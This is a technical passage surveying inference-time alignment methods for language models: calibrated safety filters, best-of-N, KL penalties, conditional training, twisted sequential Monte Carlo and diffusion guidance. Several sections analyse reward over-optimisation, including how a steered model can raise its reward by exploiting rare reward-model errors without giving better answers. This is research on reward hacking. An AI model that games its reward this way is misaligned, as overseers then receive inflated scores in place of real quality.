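[c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − p) / p]

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, as the base model writes. These odds start at (1 − p)/p. Among responses that end safely, the expected odds after the next token equal the current odds. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with this property has a probability of at most 1/K of ever reaching K times its starting value. V falls to c only if the odds reach (1 − c)/c, which gives the bound.

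With p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, at most 11 percent of safe responses are affected. The bound reaches 100 percent when c equals p, so it gives no guarantee for prompts that the base model answers safely with probability below c. For the average over prompts, the second factor is the ratio of unsafe to safe responses in all the base model's traffic. If 86 percent of responses are safe, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 16 percent of the safe ones.

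The theorem requires exact values of V, and the estimates are far from exact. Einbinder and colleagues estimate V with a small network trained on the language model's internal activations. The network separates safe from unsafe responses well (AUROC 0.94 to 0.96), but its probabilities are poorly calibrated (ECE 0.13 to 0.20). The training partly explains the poor calibration. Unsafe examples are scarce, so the loss gives them a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. With those weights alone, the best prediction for a response that is safe 86 percent of the time would be 72 percent.

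To restore the guarantee, they use conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples without assuming anything about the quality of the scores. They let the base model respond to 1,000 new prompts, keep the safe responses and record the lowest estimated V in each. They then choose the highest threshold c that keeps the share of these values below it just under a chosen level α. A new safe response then triggers an intervention with probability at most α, as long as new prompts come from the same source as the old ones. This limits disruption to safe responses but does not limit how many unsafe ones get through.

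On prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, 84 percent of the base model's responses were safe. With α at 0.05, the filter left 83 percent of responses unchanged and did not measurably improve safety. With α at 0.45, it left 44 percent unchanged, and 93.5 percent of responses were safe, but only 45 percent were helpful, compared with 50 percent at the lower setting.

The filter draws up to 40 candidate tokens at each step. If none passes, it uses the one with the highest estimate. At α = 0.85, the filter used this fallback at least once in about 70 percent of responses to these prompts.

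Einbinder and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the value estimates and comparing the filter with controlled decoding, which follows the Gibbs rule. The columns give the noise as a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation. Each entry is the percentage of responses that were safe, with a standard error of about 2 points.

| Prompts and method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
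| HH-RLHF, filter | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 90.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 93.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, controlled decoding | 79.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails, filter | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| BeaverTails, controlled decoding | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The filter did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but it already led without noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost 6 points at the highest noise level, while controlled decoding did as well as it had without noise. The experiment is also a weak test of the claim that exponentials magnify errors. To match the two methods' constraints on V, Einbinder and colleagues ran controlled decoding at λ = 0.2, the lowest strength they tried. At that strength, a token certain to lead to a safe outcome gets only 1.22 times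 the weight of one certain to lead to an unsafe outcome, so noise in V can have little effect.

All these safety figures come from a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, acting as judge, and the same model labelled the responses used to train the value network. If it mislabels some kind of harmful answer as safe, the network learns the error, the filter lets the answer through, and the evaluation counts it as a success. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 91.4 percent, after adjusting its instructions to improve agreement. The 8.6 percent disagreement rate is nearly as large as the gain in safety on HH-RLHF.

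### Choosing the condition from calibration data

A threshold can also apply to the finished text, which turns an imperfect score into a yes-or-no condition. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., 2026) uses this approach to reduce false claims. A second language model rates its confidence in each claim of a response, assuming the earlier claims are true. The product of these ratings is the response's score S, and the target is the base model's distribution conditioned on S ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold.

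If every rating were a calibrated probability given the earlier claims and ratings, S would be the probability that the whole response is correct. Setting τ to 0.9 would then keep the error rate below 10 percent. Real ratings are far from calibrated, so the method sets τ using prompts with labeled responses.

It also adds a fixed reply such as "I don't know" to the prior with probability 0.1. This reply always passes and counts as correct, so the posterior exists even if every other response fails. The threshold is then found in four steps.

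1. For each calibration prompt, draw 20 responses, score them, and label each according to whether it contains a false claim.
2. For every possible τ, calculate how often a sampler that chose among the passing responses and the fixed reply would return a false claim.
3. Replace this error rate with the highest one found at τ or any stricter threshold.
4. Average over the prompts, counting one extra prompt as a certain failure, and choose the lowest τ at which the average is no higher than the limit α.

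The third step is necessary because a stricter threshold can raise the error rate. Each of the 20 responses has a prior probability of 0.045. If eight pass and two of them contain false claims, the error rate for that prompt is 0.09 / (0.1 + 0.36), or 20 percent. If a stricter threshold leaves only two, one of which contains a false claim, the error rate is 0.045 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 24 percent. The method therefore uses 24 percent as the error rate at both thresholds.

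The average error rate on new prompts from the same source is then at most α, however poor the scores are. Poor scores only make the sampler abstain more often. This guarantee applies to a sampler that draws 20 new responses and chooses among them. For the exact posterior, it holds only in the limit of many responses per prompt.

The difference can be large when the fixed reply has a very small prior probability. Suppose that probability is 0.001, and the only responses that pass make up 1 percent of the base model's output and are all false. If the sampler draws twenty drafts, they include such a response only 18 percent of the time, so it usually abstains. Sampling from the exact posterior would produce a false response 91 percent of the time. A developer who replaces the sampler with a more accurate one may therefore have to recalibrate the threshold.

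Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on short biographies and mathematics problems. It stayed within the chosen error limits, as did an earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) that deletes doubtful claims from finished responses. At strict limits, the new method gave complete mathematical solutions more often, because deleting a step usually ruins a solution. For biographies, a judge preferred the earlier method's edited texts on average when abstentions were counted. A slightly smaller share of the biographies that the new method did write were free of errors. The new method can therefore meet its limit by abstaining more often without making the answers it gives more reliable.

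In safety steering, the fixed reply would be a refusal and the labels would mark harmful responses. The limit would apply to the average over all prompts. If a tenth of the prompts were hostile and the rest caused no harm, a 5 percent limit would permit harmful answers to half of the hostile prompts. Calibrating separately for each group of prompts would address this, but it requires labelled data. When Du and colleagues reset their thresholds for each language, 50 labelled items closed about half the gap to 95 percent accuracy, and 500 closed nearly all of it.

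## Asking a language model for high-reward text

A calibrated threshold limits how often a model gives bad answers. Many developers go further and ask for the highest-scoring text they can get. They can sample many texts and keep the one that a reward model rates highest, or they can train a language model on text labelled with its reward and then prompt it with a high label. Both methods condition the model on a high score, so the result depends on how closely high scores correspond to high quality.

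### Inferring quality from a noisy score

Suppose a text's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. If a text scores s above average, its expected quality is then only s/2 above average. The other half of the score is, on average, a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula:

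expected quality above average = (score above average) · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of a high score reflects quality, on average. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. But under these assumptions, text with a higher score is still better on average, so selecting more strictly never lowers the average quality.

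That changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential decay. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than quality does, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the texts above it falls back to the average of all texts, an effect they call catastrophic Goodhart.

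The table compares two kinds of error when quality follows a standard normal distribution. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed error is never negative and exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.87.

| Texts scoring above | Average quality with normal error | Average quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.28 |
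| 3 | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 2, the two errors do about equal damage, so a test at that level would not distinguish them. Raising the threshold from 9 to 10 makes quality that high more than 10,000 times rarer, but makes an error that large only 1.3 times rarer. Almost every text that scores above 10 therefore scores that high because of the error.

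Thin tails are not enough if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exact for texts more than one standard deviation from average quality. For the mediocre texts in between, it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. This score is unbiased at every level of quality, but the very highest scores nearly all belong to mediocre texts. The average quality of the selected texts approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, however strict the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among mediocre texts the better ones are likelier to pass.)

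### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to keep a model away from texts that the reward model misjudges. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the base model, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily small.

The heavy-tailed error in the table shows how a steered model can gain reward without giving better answers. The error exceeds a million with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. If a steered model raises that probability to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the base model, its average reward rises by about 15, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.0003. The whole gain comes from the one answer in 100,000 that exploits the reward model's error.

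The exponential tilt doesn't exist for such a reward, because its normalising constant, the average of exp(reward / beta), is infinite. Using the logarithm of a safety likelihood as the reward avoids this problem, because that logarithm can't exceed 0. A judge can still give a bad text the top rating, but the reward can't give any text unlimited weight.

The tilt works well when the score's errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality. Since exp((quality + error) / beta) is the product of exp(quality / beta) and exp(error / beta), the error doesn't affect the tilted distribution of quality, and average quality is as high as it would be with a perfect score at the same beta. But some of the KL divergence goes into raising the error. If quality and error are normal with equal variance, half of it does, so the gain in quality for a given divergence is smaller by a factor of √2.

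Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They found that one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that used the highest-reward sequence they found in 1 percent of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the base model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They conclude that these reward models probably have thin-tailed errors, though a stronger search might find worse cases.

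### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling draws N texts from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. Let u(x) be the share of the base model's texts that score lower than x. Text x wins if the other N − 1 drafts all score lower, which has probability u(x)^(N−1), and it can be any one of the N drafts. Without ties, the output distribution is therefore

q(x) = p(x) · N · u(x)^(N−1)

The best-of-N distribution is an exact posterior whose likelihood is the probability that N − 1 fresh drafts would all score lower than x, and whose normalising constant is 1/N. It is also an exponential tilt with a beta of 1/(N − 1), where the reward is log u(x), the logarithm of the text's rank. Changing the scores without changing their order therefore has no effect on best-of-N.

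The formula also gives the KL divergence from the base model. Under q, the average of log u is −1/N, so the average of log(q/p) is

log N − (N − 1)/N

If texts can tie, this expression is only an upper bound. Suppose a yes-or-no judge accepts 10 percent of the base model's texts, and best-of-16 picks at random among the accepted drafts, or among all 16 if the judge rejects every one. It returns an accepted text 81 percent of the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.42, below the bound of 1.84. Rejection sampling would instead keep drawing until the judge accepted a text.

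The distribution of the scores affects how closely best-of-N matches a tilt by the score itself. The table compares the two for scores with a standard normal distribution. The last column is the KL divergence of best-of-N from the tilt with the same average score.

| N | KL from base model | Average score, best-of-N | Average score, tilt at the same KL | KL from tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
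| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.66 |

Best-of-N comes within 10 percent of the tilt's average score, but its scores are less spread out, and the difference grows with N. The standard deviation of the tilted scores stays at 1, while that of best-of-1,000 scores is only about 1/3.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

With real reward models, selecting more strictly for high reward eventually makes the answers worse, which is known as reward over-optimisation. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which first rose and later fell.

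For best-of-N, the change in the gold score fits d · (a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants for each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted results up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d · (a − b·log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

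Independent normal errors can't explain a falling gold score, because they only make the gains smaller. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in reward models depend on quality, so that the texts with the most inflated proxy scores tend to be bad.

In these experiments, a KL penalty gave no more protection than stopping training early. It changed how far reinforcement learning moved from the base model, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same as without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach its peak gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too loose or too strict for another.

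The best stopping point also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model this as choosing among texts with independent, normally distributed quality. If the KL divergence is at most K and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of texts, the expected gain in quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

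Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the fraction of all texts that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M texts. The data contain no information about any other text, so the developer can do no better than pick the best relevant text among those 2M.

In this model, optimising beyond a KL divergence of about log(pM) brings no further gain. Since best-of-N has a KL divergence of about log N − 1, the useful number of drafts grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain grows very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

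Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and found the N at which best-of-N had the highest gold score. Those peaks followed a straight line in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while lines in √M and M fitted much worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. For the larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better than log M by a statistically significant margin. The exponential tilt gave the same pattern as best-of-N.

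These peaks are the best a developer could hope for, because finding them required the gold score. A developer who sees only the proxy's score doesn't know where to stop.

### Pessimistic corrections

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how far best-of-N falls short of the best achievable quality. Part of the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/N, because more drafts make it more likely that at least one is good. Another part can grow as √N · ε, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's texts. The formula for q(x) explains this second part, because it shows that best-of-N makes no text more than N times as common as before. The average squared error therefore rises at most N-fold, and the root-mean-square error at most √N-fold.

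Suppose one draft in 400 is gibberish that the reward model rates 1 although its true quality is 0, and the model correctly rates every other draft 0.5. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.05, but best-of-16 returns gibberish 4 percent of the time, best-of-400 63 percent, and best-of-2,000 more than 99 percent.

The ideal N balances the two parts, leaving a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot do better on some problems, whereas the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to ε. With an error of 0.001, these shortfalls are about 0.01 and 0.001, up to constants. Best-of-N also achieves a shortfall proportional to ε if good answers are common enough in the base model's output and N is chosen well.

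Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a text becomes far more common than before. Its target is

q(x) = p(x) · max(0, (r(x) − c) / beta)

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. A text's weight now grows in a straight line with its reward instead of exponentially. The method estimates c from a batch of drafts and then uses rejection sampling. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, this takes on the order of ten drafts, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues point out that rejection sampling from the exponential tilt can need exp(1/beta) drafts, which is about 22,000.

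In the gibberish example, with beta at 0.1, the exponential tilt produces gibberish 27 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the chi-squared target. For a fixed beta, drawing more drafts only brings the output closer to the chi-squared target, so quality can't fall below a guaranteed level as it can with best-of-N. The method is pessimistic because it treats rare texts with very high rewards as probable mistakes, and it would suppress that one draft in 400 just as strongly if it were brilliant instead of gibberish.

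Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school math problems from the GSM8K test set, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the unsteered model, with standard errors of about 1. Best-of-N used 8,192 drafts.

| Reward model | Size in parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | 0.9 |
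| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

Pessimism prevented a clear loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. The comparison somewhat favours pessimism, because the researchers report its results at the best setting of beta but did not tune N. They suspect that right-or-wrong grading suits best-of-N, and that the differences might be larger on harder tests, such as grading whole proofs.

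### Weighing helpfulness against harm

A reward model for helpfulness alone may prefer dangerous answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, therefore add a second model that estimates the harm, or cost, of each answer. They look for the distribution that maximises reward minus the usual KL penalty while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. The solution is an exponential tilt with the combined score

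reward − lambda · cost

The method, LARA, finds lambda from a set of sample prompts and answers. The average cost under the tilt never rises as lambda increases, so a binary search finds the smallest lambda that meets the limit. Developers can then use the combined score in any sampler. The calculation is exact for the tilt, whereas best-of-N selects by rank and only approximates it.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B with prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They calibrated lambda on 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. For a harm score limit of −4, this gave a lambda of 0.6. With that lambda, best-of-20 prefers an answer that is one point more harmful if it is more than 0.6 points more helpful. The answers it chose had an average harm score of −4.13, just within the limit. A limit of −4.5 required a lambda of 17, and no lambda could meet a limit of −5, because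 best-of-20 can only choose among the answers the base model writes.

Among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, best-of-20 with this lambda had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by separate reward and cost models on 1,024 test prompts. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which fine-tunes the model on preference data, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes with reinforcement learning under a cost limit, did better still. Three methods that steer each token were more harmless than the unsteered model but less helpful. Controlled decoding was the most harmless of the three and the only one that trained a network to predict the final reward from a prefix. The other two used ratings less suited to unfinished text.

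When GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers, best-of-20 got nearly the same harmlessness grades with lambda at 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the grader. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models, so it may have graded overall quality twice. But over-optimisation could produce the same pattern. If the cost models used for selection and evaluation make similar mistakes, a higher lambda would improve the measured cost without making answers safer. Human ratings could show which explanation is right, but the study has none.

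The cost limit, like the calibrated thresholds, applies only to the average over all prompts, so an assistant could meet it and still occasionally cause severe harm.

### Training on text labelled with its reward

A developer can also build the condition into training, instead of selecting among drafts the model has already written. In conditional training, a classifier or reward model labels each training text, for example with a special token for "good" or "bad" at the start. The language model learns to predict the text that follows each label, and the developer later prompts it with the "good" label.

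The idea has precursors in reinforcement learning. Schmidhuber's upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and the Decision Transformer (Chen and colleagues, 2021) train a network on records of past behaviour labelled with their total reward, or return. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high return, and the network predicts the actions that would go with it.

Under ideal conditions, conditional training recovers the posterior exactly. Ordinary training minimises the forward KL divergence from the data, so a flexible enough model with enough data learns

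p(text | good) = p(text) · p(good | text) / p(good)

The prior is now the distribution of the training texts, and the likelihood is the probability that the labeller calls a text good. If the household-cleaner answers were the training data and the labeller approved them at the judge's rates, a model prompted with "good" would give general advice 79 percent of the time, which is the posterior probability of that kind of answer.

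The model also doesn't need a separate estimate of the intermediate likelihood. Its probability for the next token, given the prefix and the label "good", already accounts for the chance that the finished text will be good. Generating one text therefore gives a sample from the posterior without discarding any drafts.

Korbak and colleagues compared several ways of using human preferences during pretraining, when a language model learns from large amounts of text, in experiments published in 2023. Conditional training gave better alignment than the other methods and held up better against hostile prompts. Using preferences from the start of pretraining tended to work better than adding them only during fine-tuning.

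Conditioning on a numerical label has the same weakness as selecting on a noisy score. If half the variance in the scores is error, even a model that has learned the posterior perfectly will write text with an average quality of 2 when asked for a score of 4.

**Labels rarer than any in training.** Suppose the scores of 10 million training texts follow a standard normal distribution. About three of them will exceed 5, and there is only a 1 percent chance that any exceeds 6. Training gives a model no information about what a text with a score of 6 looks like, so its output when asked for one depends on how the network extrapolates.

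A label that occurs in the training data can still be too rare to learn well. If a label appears on one text in 10,000, a model with an average KL divergence of 0.001 from the training data could have a divergence of 10 for that label. A common label can also be rare for a particular kind of prompt. For example, "good" may appear on most of the training data but on hardly any replies to requests for weapons. Rejection sampling would reveal this by discarding nearly every draft, but a conditionally trained model produces a reply immediately, with no sign that it is extrapolating.

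A model asked for a high reward can favor actions that earned one only by luck. Suppose a cautious action always earns a reward of 7, while a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. Every record with a reward of 10 comes from a gamble, so a model asked for 10 will always gamble, and its average reward will be 1. This inference about past records is correct, but asking for a high reward doesn't make the gamble more likely to succeed.

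Labels that depend on what users do with an answer cause the same problem. Suppose half the people who ask a certain question are harmless and half are hostile, and the text doesn't reveal which. Past assistants answered fully half the time and refused otherwise, and full answers to hostile users led to harm. Of the records labelled "no harm", a third contain full answers, all given to harmless users. A model trained on this label answers fully a third of the time, but half its users are hostile, so 17 percent of conversations end in harm. The model matches the posterior over answers, where the likelihood of no harm is 0.5 for a full answer and 1 for a refusal, but it can't match the posterior over whole conversations because it doesn't control who asks.

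A model trained on mislabelled text learns the labeller's posterior, including its errors. Like any judge's errors, these tend to do the most damage on hostile prompts, and the same bound limits how far they can move the posterior.

Such errors are harder to correct after conditional training than with best-of-N, because the developer has to relabel the data and train again instead of just replacing the reward model. However, a model that has learned the posterior for a yes-or-no label generates any mislabelled text with a probability of at most 1/Z times its share of the training data, where Z is the share of texts labelled "good". With best-of-N, that limit is N times, so drawing more drafts can amplify the reward model's worst mistakes further.

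## Samplers that correct the bias, and what they cost

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the posterior for whatever likelihood the developer has stated, without any training or estimate of the intermediate likelihood. Its weakness is that it needs 1/Z drafts on average for each output it keeps, which is 2 drafts if half of the base model's outputs pass and 10,000 if only 0.01 percent do. The number also varies a lot between requests. At a pass rate of 0.01 percent, one request in 20 takes more than 30,000 drafts.

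Zhao and colleagues add that rejection sampling is exact only if the developer knows an upper limit on the weights. A probability can't exceed 1, so a safety likelihood meets this condition. For an exponential tilt, the program keeps a draft with probability exp((r − r_max) / beta), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If the developer overestimates r_max by 0.5, the program needs about 150 times as many drafts at beta = 0.1.

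### Importance weights

Importance sampling works with a fixed number of drafts. The program draws K outputs from some proposal distribution q and gives each one the weight

w(x) = p(x) · L(x) / q(x)

where p is the prior and L the safety likelihood. It then returns one of the K outputs, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. If the proposal is the base model itself, the weight is just L(x).

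The result is only approximate for a finite K. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the full answer has a probability of 60 percent under the base model and 45 percent under the posterior. Importance sampling returns it 53 percent of the time with two drafts and 46 percent with ten.

Ten drafts are enough there because the weights differ by at most a factor of two. If only one output in 10,000 is safe, ten drafts will almost certainly all have weights near zero, and choosing among them then achieves nothing. A better proposal would help. If the proposal q were the posterior, every weight would equal Z and a single draft would be enough.

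### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies importance weights while it is still generating the texts, so it can drop unpromising ones early. Zhao and colleagues use a "twisted" version for language models, in which a trained network computes an estimate ĥ of the intermediate likelihood for every partial text. The procedure has five steps.

1. Start K copies of the prompt and add one token to each, drawn from a proposal q.
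2. Multiply two ratios to get the weight of each partial text: p(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix) and ĥ(prefix + token) / ĥ(prefix).
3. Draw K partial texts from this set with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising texts get copied and others disappear.
4. Repeat until the last token, where the judge's actual rating L replaces ĥ in the weight.
5. Return one finished text, chosen in proportion to the final weights.

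The three-answer example shows why a wrong ĥ doesn't spoil the result. Suppose again that the estimate for "Sure" is 0.5 instead of 0.633. Under the token-by-token rule, this error raises refusals from 15 to 18 percent.

Suppose we run SMC with 1,000 texts, using the base model as the proposal. About 900 open with "Sure" and have weight 0.5, and 100 open with "Sorry" and have weight 1. Resampling turns these into about 818 and 182, which is temporarily too many refusals. The 818 texts then become 545 full answers and 273 partial ones. Their final weights are the judge's ratings divided by the earlier estimate, which gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for a full answer and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a partial one. A refusal has weight 1. The weighted shares are 45, 40 and 15 percent, the same as in the posterior.

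This works for any number of tokens because each estimate multiplies a text's weight at one step and divides it at the next, so the estimates cancel and only the judge's final rating is left. The only error SMC can't repair is an estimate of zero for a prefix that could have ended safely, because no copy of that prefix survives.

With a limited number of texts, though, a bad estimate can cause a large error. Suppose the network is right about "Sure" but gives "Sorry" 0.001 instead of 1. Only about one run in six will still have a refusal after resampling. That refusal then has a weight of 1,000, as much as all the other texts together, but the other runs have no refusals, so the sampler refuses only about 8 percent of the time overall. With 100,000 texts per run, it would refuse close to the correct 15 percent of the time.

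Resampling may also leave many of the finished texts in one run with the same opening, so they are not independent samples. A developer who wants several varied answers has to run the whole procedure several times.

Zhao and colleagues show that the best proposal for a single step is the familiar token-by-token rule, which multiplies p(token | prefix) by ĥ(prefix + token). With this proposal, the weight is N(s)/ĥ(s), where N(s) is the average of ĥ over the tokens that the base model might add to the prefix s. If ĥ isn't self-consistent, the inverse of this ratio builds up as an error over a long text when the rule is used alone. SMC measures this error at each step and corrects for it.

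Zhao and colleagues train ĥ by raising its value on partial texts from the target distribution and lowering it on partial texts from the distribution that the current ĥ implies. This minimises a forward KL divergence at every length, which they prefer because it discourages low values of ĥ on openings that might still end well. If rejection sampling is too slow to supply texts from the target, they use weighted samples.

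They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, with the condition that a classifier be more than 99 percent sure the story is toxic. Developers look for such outputs to test a model or train it against them. Rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of drafts to find one such story. Importance sampling from the base model generally found none, even with the largest number of drafts tried. SMC with the same proposal eventually came close to the target. Using the learned ĥ in the proposal gave near-exact samples with orders of magnitude fewer texts. At that point resampling made no difference, presumably because the estimates left little error to correct.

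Fine-tuning a model on exact samples sometimes works better than using learned estimates. Zhao and colleagues had plenty of exact samples for a different task, writing the middle of a text whose ending was fixed. Fine-tuning on those samples gave a reverse KL divergence of 13.3 from the target, compared with 20.3 for the best of four ways of learning ĥ and 23.9 for their own way of learning it. These figures are for single texts without resampling.

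### Two successors from 2026

Learning ĥ is hardest when the target is far from the base model, because a few samples then carry nearly all the weight and training depends on them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore approach the target in stages. At each stage they find the distribution closest to the target whose KL divergence from the current sampler is below a fixed limit. They do this by raising the importance weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1/4, for instance, a weight of 10,000 becomes 10. They then fit ĥ to the reweighted samples and start the next stage. On both text diffusion models and image generators, they report better scores than other steering methods with the same inference budget. They also report a trade-off between quality and diversity.

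*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also uses rejection sampling, but applies it to each generation step. The program proposes a next step, accepts it with probability ĥ/C, and otherwise proposes another. For exact results, the ceiling C must be at least as large as any value of ĥ. Using one ceiling for all situations wastes proposals. If ĥ lies between 0.010 and 0.012 for every available next step, a ceiling of 1 leads to about 90 proposals per accepted step, while a ceiling of 0.012 leads to about one.

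The method learns a ceiling on ĥ that depends on the unfinished output. It lets ĥ exceed this ceiling in a small fraction of cases, which makes the most promising steps slightly too rare. On a two-dimensional test problem, the method matched the rewards of exact stepwise rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer calls to the base model, and those of best-of-N with 7 times fewer. On LLaDA, a diffusion language model, it used 20 to 40 percent fewer calls than best-of-N for a fixed prompt.

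Unlike SMC, this method doesn't correct errors in ĥ. Madhow and colleagues bound the effect of these errors, but the bound can be very loose. For example, if rewards divided by beta lie between −2 and 2, and log ĥ has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the bound on the total variation distance is 2.7. This is uninformative because that distance never exceeds 1. With the same error and scaled rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, the bound is 0.14.

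### Averaging over finished images

Image guidance has the additional problem that methods like DPS rate the average of the possible finished images. Geyfman and colleagues replace this with ratings of actual finished images in a method called Calibrated Bayesian Guidance. At each noisy image x_t, the base model runs to the end K times with fresh noise, which gives K finished images x₁ to x_K. The judge rates each one, and these ratings become weights, w_i = L(x_i). The estimate of the posterior score is

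[a · (weighted average of the x_i) − x_t] / b²

where a and b are again the factors that mix picture and noise. By Tweedie's formula, the prior's score is the same expression with the ordinary average in place of the weighted one. So the method steers by changing which clean image the sampler aims at.

In the gunman example, x_t could become a man aiming left or a man aiming right, both rated 0.1. DPS pushes towards a double exposure that the judge rates higher than either. Calibrated Bayesian Guidance correctly applies no push, because equal ratings give equal weights and the weighted average is then the ordinary average. If half of the finished images show the gunman and half show a street scene rated 0.6, the gunman's share of the weighted average falls from 1/2 to 1/7, which is also his share of the exact posterior.

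The same estimator avoids the error that comes from multiplying the guidance by a strength gamma. Raising each weight to the power gamma before averaging targets the prior times L^gamma, so a noisy image's small chance of a top rating counts in proportion to its probability.

The method also doesn't need the judge's gradient, so unlike DPS, it can steer with a yes-or-no judge. But at least one of the K images has to pass. If K = 50 and each image has a 1 percent chance of passing, all of them will fail about 60 percent of the time, and the weighted average is then undefined.

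Geyfman and colleagues also tested a gradient-based version, which differentiates the ratings through the whole generation process. It usually needed more samples, because large gradients from a few highly rated images dominated the estimate. The table gives classifier scores (0.5 is ideal) on their five problems with known posteriors.

| Method | Average | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|---|
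| Calibrated Bayesian Guidance, no gradients | 0.527 | 0.505 | 0.584 |
| Calibrated Bayesian Guidance, with gradients | 0.681 | 0.507 | 0.852 |
| Loss-Guided Diffusion | 0.750 | 0.558 | 0.894 |
| DPS | 0.803 | 0.633 | 0.998 |

As the theory predicts, both versions of Calibrated Bayesian Guidance improved with more computation. The tests were favourable in that the priors were simple distributions, so formulas could produce perfect finished samples with very little computation.

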